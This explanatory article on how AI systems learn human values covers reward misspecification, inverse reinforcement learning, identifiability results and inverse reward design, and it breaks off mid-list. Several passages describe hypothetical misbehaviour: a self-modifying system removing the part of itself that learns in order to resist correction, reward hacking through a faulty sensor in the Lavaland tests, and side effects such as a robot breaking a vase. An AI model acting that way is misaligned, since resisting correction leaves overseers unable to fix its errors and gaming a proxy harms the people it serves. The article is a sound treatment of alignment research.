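# How AI systems can learn human values from data and real-world correction

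## What it means for a machine to learn human values

Value learning means having a machine infer what people want from evidence, instead of having a programmer specify it. The evidence can be people's behaviour, their judgements about which of two answers is better, an objective they tried to state, or the corrections they make after the machine has acted. Value learning is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people intend. Chatbot developers already rely on one form of value learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers.

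Human values here means what people care about, including what they would endorse on reflection. This is broader than what they choose in the moment, since someone who cares about their health may still order chips.

### What a written objective leaves out

The standard illustration is a robot that tidies a home or an office. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a designer who wants a robot to move a box across a room and rewards it only for that. If a vase of water stands on the quickest route, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and there are too many such hazards to list.

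A little vocabulary makes the failure exact. At each moment the robot is in some state *s* (where it, the box and the vase are) and takes an action *a*. Its *policy*, written π, is the rule by which it picks the next action; in modern systems that rule is usually a neural network. A *reward function* R is a rule that gives a number to each outcome, here to each pair of state and action. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total reward large:

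J(π) = E[ R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ) ]

Here n is the number of steps, and E is the average over all random factors, such as a slippery floor or a person walking past.

Suppose a designer trains a robot to deliver a box, giving it 100 points for the delivery and subtracting one point per second. The most direct route breaks a vase and takes 20 seconds, while the route around the vase takes 25. Breaking the vase then earns 80 points and avoiding it earns 75, so training favours breaking it. If the designer had also subtracted 500 points for a broken vase, the totals would have been −420 and 75. The reward with this penalty is closer to the *true reward*, the reward function that would capture what the designer or user wants. Nobody observes the true reward directly, so the robot trains on a *proxy reward*, which stands in for it. In a room with no vase, the proxy and true rewards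 agree, and a designer who tests the robot there will find nothing wrong.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes misspecified rewards like this one as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and compares them to incomplete contracts. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. People cannot foresee every contingency, and drafting terms for the ones they do foresee takes effort. Contracts work anyway because courts and custom supply the missing terms. A removal man who smashed the vase could hardly defend himself by saying that his instructions mentioned only the box, but the robot has nothing beyond its reward function to fill such gaps.

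Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for disruption in general and found it harder than it sounds. Penalising every departure from the room's starting state gives the robot a reason to block changes that other people make. Measuring disruption against what would have happened had the robot gone passive fails when it is carrying something heavy, because suddenly going passive would itself do damage.

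Omissions also do more harm as the system gets better at maximising. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) examines a proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard to build a machine that produces many positive human emotions, as judged by a program that recognises faces, voices and body language. The top-scoring outcome under that goal is a vast number of easily made puppets that trigger the program. The objective does not include size or moral worth, so a strong optimiser will push both to extremes wherever that raises the count. If puppets are forbidden, the next-best route may be drugging people. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. The argument assumes a far more capable optimiser than a box-carrying robot, but the robot broke the vase for the same reason, because its objective left out something that mattered.

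### Learning the objective from examples

Value learning replaces the list of penalties with *training data*, the examples from which a system learns. For the robot, these might be recordings of people carrying boxes, ratings of its own trips, or an owner saying "not that way". A learning program then searches for a reward function, or directly for a policy, that fits the examples. If the people in the recordings walk around vases, lamps and sleeping dogs, the robot may learn to steer around a glass sculpture that nobody mentioned. Soares compared this with recognising cats in video, where hardly anyone could write the rule by hand but engineers can train a program to find one.

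Whether a system has learned human values depends on its *generalisation*, which is how it behaves in situations unlike its training data. A difference between the situations it trained on and those it meets in use is called *distribution shift*. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that learns to clean in an office and is then used on a factory floor, where the same habits could be dangerous.

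Soares retold an old parable of the field to show how such a failure can go unnoticed. Researchers train a program to spot tanks among trees. It does very well, even on photographs held back for testing, but badly on new ones. The pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and the pictures without them from a sunny day, and the program had learned to measure brightness. The test photographs had the same flaw, so they could not reveal it. A data set about values could have a similar flaw if it rated happy people highly and suffering people poorly. Those examples would fit both "happy people are good" and "things that look happy are good". Only an example of something that looks happy but isn't, such as a smiling puppet, would separate the two, and the people building the data set might easily not think to include one.

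The idea of inferring goals from evidence predates most of the worry about AI safety. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem now called inverse reinforcement learning, which is to find the reward function behind an agent's behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal and derived three algorithms, with practical uses in mind such as teaching machines a skill by demonstration. Daniel Dewey applied the idea to very intelligent machines in 2011. Dewey argued that an agent built to maximise a reward signal would often pursue goals that conflict with people's. A "value learner" should instead start with a pool of possible utility functions (numerical scores for how things turn out), weight each by its probability given the evidence so far, and act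 on the weighted average. Soares's report, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, described what would still be missing.

### Knowing, acting and being correctable

People conflate three questions when they talk about a machine "learning values." Does the system represent what people value? Does that representation guide its actions? Can people find and fix its errors in time?

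Soares stressed that a good representation of human values does not determine what a system will do. Humans know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives. Similarly, a machine could accurately predict what its designers meant and still act on whatever objective its training instilled. The analogy shows that such a gap can exist, but not how often training produces one. The gap is also hard to look for. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) lists identifying a system's values from its physical or computational structure as an unsolved philosophical problem. If a language model can explain why a stranger's vase matters, that is evidence about what it represents, but it takes a separate test to find out whether a robot running on that model walks around the vase. The dispute over how well OpenAI's GPT-4 grasps human values is partly about this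 difference between representing values and acting on them.

*Correction* is information that people give a system after it has acted and that changes what it does next. For a robot carrying boxes, good correction can make up for a poor grasp of values. If it breaks a vase and its owner objects, it can learn to avoid breaking the others. One problem is that asking people is slow. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but set aside stray mobile phones, and it cannot check with the whole office about every object. Soares described a more serious problem with systems that can modify themselves. Suppose such a system already gives happy-looking puppets a high rating, and its model of the world predicts that more training data would lower that rating. If it simply takes the highest-rated action available, it may remove the part of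 itself that learns. Researchers call not resisting correction *corrigibility*, and in 2015 Soares knew of no complete proposal for building it into a system.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much a system has to learn depends on what people want it to do. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's Arbital essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two ends of a spectrum. A system at the narrow end learns what a person is trying to do at the moment, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. A system at the ambitious end learns what the person wants over the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it after their death. If humanity vanished, such a system could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted.

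*What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) defines the ambitious version as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, one that captures what humans care about, and then maximising it more capably than humans could. To ask whether this is possible even in principle, Shah assumed unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including the reactions of people placed in simulated worlds with false memories. Without these assumptions, the system may act before its estimate has settled, or meet situations in which the learned function no longer holds. A reader objected that people given different lives would end up with different values, so the experiment might have no single answer. Shah replied that anyone who accepts this has good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed, and considered the ambitious goal probably the wrong one to aim for.

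Nearly all practical work on value learning has been of the narrow kind. Christiano thought researchers worried about powerful AI had been too quick to dismiss it. The things a person wants right now include "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" and understanding their own wishes better. A system that learned those aims robustly could pursue them ingeniously and keep asking questions as circumstances changed, without ever settling what a good future looks like. But Christiano also worried that a sufficiently clever machine will make plans no human would have thought of, and that understanding someone's immediate tasks may be little help in judging those plans. How far narrow learning can go is an empirical question, and Christiano acknowledged that the relationship between the two kinds is poorly understood.

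### Preferences and values

A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another, shown by a choice or a stated judgement. Preferences are convenient because people express them constantly and computers can store them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field has based its theory on preferences because of this convenience. The paper calls a preference a "thin" concept because it records that one option is better but not why. Values such as honesty, health or beauty are "thick" because they describe something as well as commending it, and people form their preferences from these values.

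The reasons behind a preference matter most when circumstances change. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives an example from American law, which traditionally gave landowners ownership of everything above their land, without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946, presumably because landowners lost little they cared about and everyone gained the ability to fly. A machine that had recorded only the old preference would have classed every overflight as trespass. It would have needed the reasons behind the preference to recognise that the rule could be relaxed.

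People's choices can also fail to reflect what they want. Sotala cites a test in which three-year-olds see a tray of five treats and a tray of two, and receive whichever tray they do *not* point at. They often point at the five, and so get the two, although they understand the rule. An observer who assumed that the children were choosing what they wanted would wrongly conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

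Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add two objections to the reward formula. A sum of rewards for single moments cannot express the wish to keep a promise unless each state records that someone made one. A single number also implies that any two outcomes are comparable, but a person choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort under a dictatorship may find neither option better and still not consider them equal. They acknowledge that reward functions are useful largely because they are compact, while an exhaustive list of comparisons would give almost no guidance on a new case. They suggest modeling evaluation and weighing-up as separate steps that come before a choice.

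For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), some of them at Google, scored 94 papers on value alignment against a list of questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. The heavy reliance on preferences was close to guaranteed, because the team drew its sample from papers that cite four well-known works, all on training AI systems from human preferences or on assistants built that way. The scoring was also rough, since pairs of readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even with a generous allowance for error, most of the papers do not explain what they mean by values. One exception is OpenAI's 2022 work on training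 GPT-3 to follow instructions. Its researchers wrote that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

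## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function behind someone's behaviour from *demonstrations*, which are records of situations and what people did in them. It also uses a model of how people choose and a *prior*, an initial estimate of how likely each candidate reward function is. It combines these into a *posterior*, the probability of each candidate given the demonstrations.

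The method works at scale in narrow settings. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published application. Google Maps researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

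### From choices to a reward function

Ng and Russell's original algorithms assumed that the demonstrator always acts optimally. People slip up, so most later work uses a more forgiving model, the *noisily rational* (or Boltzmann-rational) choice rule:

P(action) = exp(β × value of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule by assuming that the person settles for "good enough". If an observer knows only how far such a person falls short of the best option on average, this rule adds the fewest further assumptions.

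Suppose a diner chooses between salad and cake, and salad is worth one point more to them. With two options the rule reduces to

P(salad) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the value of salad minus the value of cake. With β = 1 the diner picks salad 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99% of the time.

An observer can use the same rule to infer preferences from choices. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that salad is worth one point more than cake or one point less, and takes β to be 1. The diner would choose salad 73% of the time under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, so each salad multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 2.7. After three salads the odds are about 20 to 1, and the observer is 95% sure that the diner prefers salad. An observer who took β to be 0.1 would be only 57% sure after the same three lunches, because a careless chooser's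 choices reveal little about what they prefer. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this Bayesian version of IRL in 2007. Realistic problems have far too many candidate reward functions to list, so learners approximate the calculation.

### What the choices leave open

Now suppose the observer doesn't know β. If the diner picks salad 73% of the time, a gap of 1 with β = 1 fits, and so does a gap of 10 with β = 0.1, because only the product of the gap and β affects the choices. Observing another thousand lunches would make the 73% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. The gap and β are not *identifiable* from these choices, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind couldn't single out one answer.

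The ambiguity is harmless if an assistant only needs to know which dish to order, since salad scores higher than cake either way, but it matters when the assistant has to weigh lunch against something else. If the assistant already subtracts three points for a long queue, it should queue for the salad when salad scores 10 points more than cake, and choose cake when the difference is only 1 point.

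Ng and Russell had faced a starker version of the problem. If the reward is zero everywhere, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. The noisily rational rule avoids this for the diner, because a zero reward predicts a 50:50 split. But Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour, so they needed another way to choose between reward functions. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they preferred reward functions that made the demonstrator's action much better than the next best one, and they penalised large rewards so that most states would get none. These conventions are sensible, but the demonstrations provide no evidence for them.

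Behaviour that unfolds over time adds another ambiguity. A person may do something for its own sake or for what it leads to, so the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the rewards expected afterwards. A commuter who takes the number 7 bus every morning may want to get to the office or may enjoy riding that bus. Both explanations fit every observed trip, and an observer could tell which is right only if the bus stopped going to the office.

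The general result is exact. Take any reward function r and any function h that gives a number to each state. Then define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(next state)] − h(s)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the person discounts each further step into the future. Along any course of action the added terms cancel, except for h at the starting point, which is the same whatever the person does. So r and r′ lead to identical behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the converse for noisily rational demonstrators: even if the learner knows γ and how the world responds to each action, behaviour fixes the reward only up to such a function h. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case. Setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it always fits perfectly, although it does little more than restate the behaviour.

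Such a reward can fail badly when the world changes. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after training. An ant trained by a method that doesn't separate goals from the workings of its training environment failed completely. Another method split the learned function into a reward and an h-like term, and an ant trained on that reward developed a new crawling gait. The proof that this split recovers the true reward holds only where each action's outcome is certain and rewards depend on the state alone.

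Observing people in different circumstances helps. If a noisily rational person acts in two environments that respond differently enough to their actions, their behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. A bus strike might provide the second environment for the commuter. Economists independently developed nearly the same mathematics to study consumers, but they often assume instead that they know the reward of one action in every state. In a 2026 study of serialised fiction, for instance, researchers set the reward for quitting a story at zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit all the observed behaviour perfectly but mispredict what people do under a new pricing scheme.

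The learner can also prefer simple rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes down the set of all rewards consistent with a policy, then narrows it by favouring those with a simple structure, such as rewards that are mostly zero. This can work when the learner knows how the demonstrator chooses. The problem is harder when the learner has to work out the demonstrator's goals and mistakes together.

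### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. They asked whether an observer with a complete and correct description of what the person would do in every situation could recover the reward.

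If a diner always picks salad, at least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for salad | Reward for cake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Salad |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Indifferent: takes salad whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Salad |

An assistant that accepted the anti-rational explanation would always serve the diner cake. The same kind of explanation fits any behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because an anti-rational planner with the reversed reward chooses the same actions as the rational planner in every environment.

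Occam's razor doesn't rule out the anti-rational diner, however odd that hypothesis seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running any explanation that fits produces the person's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into each of the explanations in the table: reward whatever the policy does and maximise, punish whatever it does and minimise, or ignore the reward and follow the policy. All three are therefore within a few lines of the shortest program that fits. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner in the correct explanation also gives an explanation of almost the same length, but with the opposite goals.

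The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which operations such as taking a maximum or flipping a sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the correct explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify, say, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The theorem doesn't depend on this conjecture, since a correct explanation as short as the degenerate ones would still only tie with them.

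The premise that the observer has only behaviour to go on is easier to challenge. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a very strong hand. She may want the money and be reasoning from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he has a better hand. She makes the same call either way, but her reasoning differs. An observer who could see the steps in her reasoning, and knew what each one stood for, could tell what she wanted. Working out what the steps stand for is much harder with a brain than with a labelled computer program.

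People constantly guess each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake, and that a machine needs some of these "normative assumptions" too. Few people would object to assuming that people usually act in ways that serve their goals, and that is enough to rule out the anti-rational diner. It helps less with someone who never saves for retirement. They may care little about old age, or they may care a great deal and plan badly, and both explanations describe a fairly reasonable person.

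### Modelling human error

Psychology can supply some of the missing assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A noisily rational model can't distinguish whether the student wanted to finish sooner or later than they did. A model that includes the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take, can infer that the student wanted to be on time. But if the learner wrongly assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasure, it may conclude that they enjoy writing through the night. The paper points out that an assistant acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

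They tested whether a machine could learn the biases from data. Their simulated demonstrators moved around small grid mazes containing rewards and hazards. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network learned how the demonstrators planned while the system inferred their rewards. Each method was scored by having a perfect planner act on the inferred rewards and measuring what share of the maximum true reward it collected. Averaged over twelve kinds of demonstrator, assuming optimal behaviour scored 67% and assuming noisy rationality scored 80%. Learning how the demonstrators planned scored 90% when the system could first study tasks with known rewards, and 86% when it could not.

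Shah and colleagues were nevertheless lukewarm about the idea, because neural networks plan imprecisely. With a perfectly rational demonstrator, an exact planning calculation scored 98% and the learned planners about 87%. The researchers judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their detailed results favor learning more than this judgment suggests, because when the demonstrator was noisily rational, the exact calculation fell to 9%, while both learned planners scored 91%.

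The experiment also showed Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The 86% system had begun with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, which built in the assumption that people are roughly rational. When the team instead had the system learn the planner and rewards together from scratch, the average score dropped to 3%. Yet this version was the best at predicting the demonstrators' moves in mazes with rearranged walls. For the rational demonstrator, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, against 64% for the version with the assumption. Accurate prediction of behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a system has found the goals behind it. The demonstrators were simulated and carried one fixed bias from task to task, which real people are unlikely to do.

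People's false beliefs mislead a learner in much the same way as their biases do. One of the simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping and walked close to a hazard. An observer who assumes that people know the risks will conclude that this demonstrator doesn't mind the hazard. A diner who skips the cake because they wrongly believe it contains nuts will likewise seem to dislike cake. Rawat and Rust note that behaviour alone doesn't separate beliefs from rewards, so economists usually assume that people's beliefs match reality. Where the reward is obvious, researchers can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. A professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so their choice of serves reveals what they believe about their chances.

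Missing features cause a different error. Many IRL systems describe each outcome by a list of features and learn a weight for each. If the diner chooses the salad because it is cheaper, but the list includes calories and not price, the system will infer that the diner cares about calories. It will then wrongly predict salad when a discount makes the cake cheaper. More records of choices from the same menu at the same prices will only increase the system's confidence in the wrong inference.

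*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed mathematically that a method that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error in its model of the demonstrator, while one that assumes noisily rational behaviour tolerates many kinds. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. These results show what is possible, but not how often it happens with real people. A longer treatment by the same two researchers, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds that how much the errors matter depends on what the system is for. For example, a system that only has to imitate a driver can work with a wrong account of the driver's motives, but one that has to infer what the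 driver wants needs an accurate account.

Irrational behaviour can even be informative if the learner models it correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person standing near a dangerous hole with two rewards beyond it. A rational person backs away whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about their preference, but an over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more.

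### Combining kinds of evidence

Demonstrations are only one way that people reveal what they want. Jeon and colleagues proposed treating many kinds of human behaviour as a *reward-rational choice*, meaning that the person chooses from a set of options and is more likely, but not certain, to choose the better ones. To learn from a piece of behaviour, the learner has to specify what else the person could have done and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to. The options are explicit when someone picks the better of two robot trips, but implicit when someone switches the robot off instead of letting it continue. Even an objective a designer writes down counts as a choice among the objectives they might have written.

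Much of what a person's choice reveals depends on what else they could have chosen. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. An unworn carpet beside a worn path suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet, even if the robot never saw them do it. Jeon and colleagues illustrate how types of feedback differ with a robot that has to reach a goal without dirtying a rug. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal, their answer shows how they feel about the rug but not the goal, whereas a full demonstration gives evidence about both.

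If the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once the reward is fixed, the learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also calculate which kind of question would teach it the most. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were most useful at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

Combining evidence will often show which of several plausible rewards is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, though, because talking and pressing buttons are also behaviour, and an anti-rational speaker would describe the opposite of what they wanted. The method also depends on knowing which options the person had. If the cake had sold out, choosing salad was no evidence about cake, and Skalse and Abate cite work showing that errors of this kind are sometimes catastrophic. Jeon and colleagues warned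 that a robot with a wrong model of people could learn a worse reward function than one a designer wrote by hand.

### Reading the objectives of language models

Researchers have recently applied IRL to language models, treating the model's text as the behaviour to explain. This is a useful test of the method because, unlike with people, the researchers know the reward used in training. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) recovered reward functions from two small Pythia models trained to produce less toxic text. The recovered rewards captured the training objective, but again several rewards fit the same behaviour.

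In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) addressed that ambiguity by estimating a posterior over possible rewards, rather than settling on a single answer as earlier work had. They trained a language model to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the true reward. Then they paired its answers with those of the original model and inferred what reward would favour the trained model's answers. They added the pairs over several rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior, and the range of plausible rewards narrowed. To check the result, they trained the original model on the inferred reward, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the true reward.

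That last test is stronger evidence than the narrowing, since a posterior can also narrow around a wrong answer if all the candidates share a mistaken assumption. Recovering the output of a toxicity classifier is still much easier than recovering human values. Training pushed the model directly towards text the classifier scored highly, and the classifier gives every text a definite score, while nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for a person's values.

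Language models can also infer rewards from behavior. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had a language model write candidate reward functions as code, and kept improving the ones that best explained expert demonstrations. The system learned accurate rewards for simulated robots and for tasks on Android phones. Because the reward is readable code, a person can inspect it before using it to train anything. If the code had a line rewarding rides on the number 7 bus, for example, a person could delete it, using knowledge of commuters that the trip records don't contain.

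## Treating a written objective as evidence: inverse reward design

Writing a reward function is a human choice, so a machine can treat it as evidence of what the person wants, much as it does a diner's choice of lunch. *Inverse reward design* (IRD) infers the true reward from the proxy reward that a designer wrote and the setting the designer wrote it for. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with the example of a robot that has to reach a pot of gold. Its designer expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot does well on her test maps but later meets lava, which she hadn't thought of. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes the function literally drives straight into it.

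On the designer's test maps, a reward that penalises lava and one that doesn't produce exactly the same behaviour, so leaving the penalty out is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. IRD compares the reward she wrote with others she could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to the way a listener interprets speech by considering what else the speaker could have said.

### Working back from the proxy

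IRD assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the world they have in mind:

P(proxy | true reward, training world) = exp(β × V) ÷ Z

V is the expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training world. As with the diner, β sets how reliably the person chooses well. Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over every proxy she could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round (∝ means "is proportional to"):

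P(true reward | proxy, training world) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × V) ÷ Z

As in many IRL systems, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of dirt cells and grass cells, and the robot has to infer the weights.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one across six dirt cells and one across four grass cells. The penalty for each dirt cell is 1 point. The designer's proxy gives each grass cell a penalty of 3 points, so the robot takes the dirt route. The robot's prior gives equal chances to a true grass penalty of 1 or 2 points per cell, and β is 1. V is −6 in both cases, because the dirt route loses 6 points whatever the grass penalty is, so only Z differs. To keep the sum in Z short, suppose the designer could have written only one other proxy, which would have sent the robot over the grass. If the true grass penalty is 2, that proxy would have earned −8,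 and she had an 88% chance of writing the one she did. If the true penalty is 1, it would have earned −4, and the chance was only 12%. The robot should therefore be 88% sure that the true grass penalty is 2.

No route on the training map crosses lava, however, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in V and in every term of Z. The designer's proxy is therefore equally likely whatever that weight is. If the prior treats the weights on lava and grass as independent, the posterior on lava's weight is the same as the prior.

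Z also makes IRD hard to compute. Each term requires solving a planning problem to find what the robot would do under a different proxy, and there may be infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over only a random sample of proxies. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over the paths the robot could take, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. In effect, the robot solves the training map using the proxy, treats the result as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and infers the reward from those demonstrations. β is higher when the designer is more reliable.

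### Acting on an uncertain reward

Suppose the robot now reaches a map with lava. Each dirt cell is still worth −1 point, and under the posterior a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. Route A crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, and route B crosses eight dirt cells.

| Value of a lava cell | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | +6 | −8 |
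| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes route A and drives into the lava. Averaging over possible rewards always gives the same plan as a single reward with the average weights. Here the average weight on lava is zero, as it was in the designer's proxy, so the robot does what it would have done if it had taken the proxy literally and skipped the inference. The robot can avoid the lava through *risk aversion*, which means giving extra weight to the bad possibilities. For example, a robot that compares worst cases takes route B.

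The same rule would make the robot avoid a cell of gold if gold was also missing from the training map, because the calculation is identical. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their robot would avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. A better prior would help. With a prior that assigned unfamiliar terrain an average of −5 points, route A would average −9, and even a robot that planned on averages would go round. But the designer's reward doesn't help in choosing that prior. One reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) for the machine-learning conference NIPS asked what to do about this and doubted that there was a universal answer.

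Another problem with worst-case planning is that the robot's choice can depend on the baseline. Rewards are relative, so the robot has to measure each route against something. If the baseline is route B, route A could turn out 6 points worse, so a cautious robot takes B. If the baseline is route A, route B could turn out 14 points worse, because lava might be worth +10, so the same rule sends the robot along A and into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines: the robot's starting point, the typical features of its paths in training, and the other paths available to it. The training paths worked best, which they attributed to the test maps being similar to the training maps.

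They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step was much safer than taking it once for the whole path. The robot has only a limited sample of candidate rewards. A single candidate used for the whole path protects the robot only if it assigns low reward to every dangerous terrain, and the sample may not include one that does.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a less extreme rule, *conditional value at risk*, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Averaged over the worst two-thirds of outcomes, route A scores −9 and still loses to route B. If route B were ten cells long, this rule would accept the lava, but the strict worst-case rule would still reject it.

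Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that averaging and worst-case planning are opposite ends of a single formula:

score = −k × log(average of exp(−reward ÷ k))

With a very large k the score is the plain average, and as k shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. Route A beats route B at k = 10, where it scores −7.1, but not at k = 5, where it scores −9.2. A common shortcut is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. The paper shows that this is exact when the uncertainty follows a bell curve, but otherwise it can be very inaccurate. At k = 1, for example, the shortcut gives route A about −37, although no candidate reward puts it below −14.

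### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which the robot moves one cell at a time. Apart from the target, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared how often a robot using IRD and a robot that followed the proxy literally entered lava cells.

The simplest version gave the robot a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, and tested for *negative side effects*, the harm a system does when its objective leaves something out. Another version tested for *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on the proxy in a way its designers did not want. The robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training, so the designer's reward could have relied on either. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target.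 A literal robot would head for the lava if its proxy relied on the wrong sensor. IRD treated rewards based on either sensor as equally plausible, and cautious planning took the robot to a target on which both sensors agreed. IRD substantially outperformed the literal robot in both versions.

A designer who forgot about lava would be unlikely to build a lava detector, so the harder versions removed it. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, which varied around a typical pattern for that cell's terrain. The designer wanted to award +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, she fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of those three terrains to predict the reward from the 50 numbers. The robot using IRD still avoided lava, with much the same results as before. Many formulas fit the familiar terrains equally well but predict different rewards for lava,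 and a cautious planner avoids cells where the predictions differ.

In the other version, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. Every method did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target. IRD also had a harder inference problem, because it had to reproduce label-based behaviour using a linear reward on the raw numbers, and the labels were not a linear function of those numbers. The paper treats both arrangements as realistic, so the poor results in this one are a serious weakness.

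The NIPS reviewers liked the formulation more than the tests. One of them called the test problems simple toys and wanted to see the method on a real task with a reward from a human. The researchers had supplied all the proxies themselves, and they listed studies with real designers as future work. They also named four technical limits:

- IRD can't work well unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward, or something close to it.
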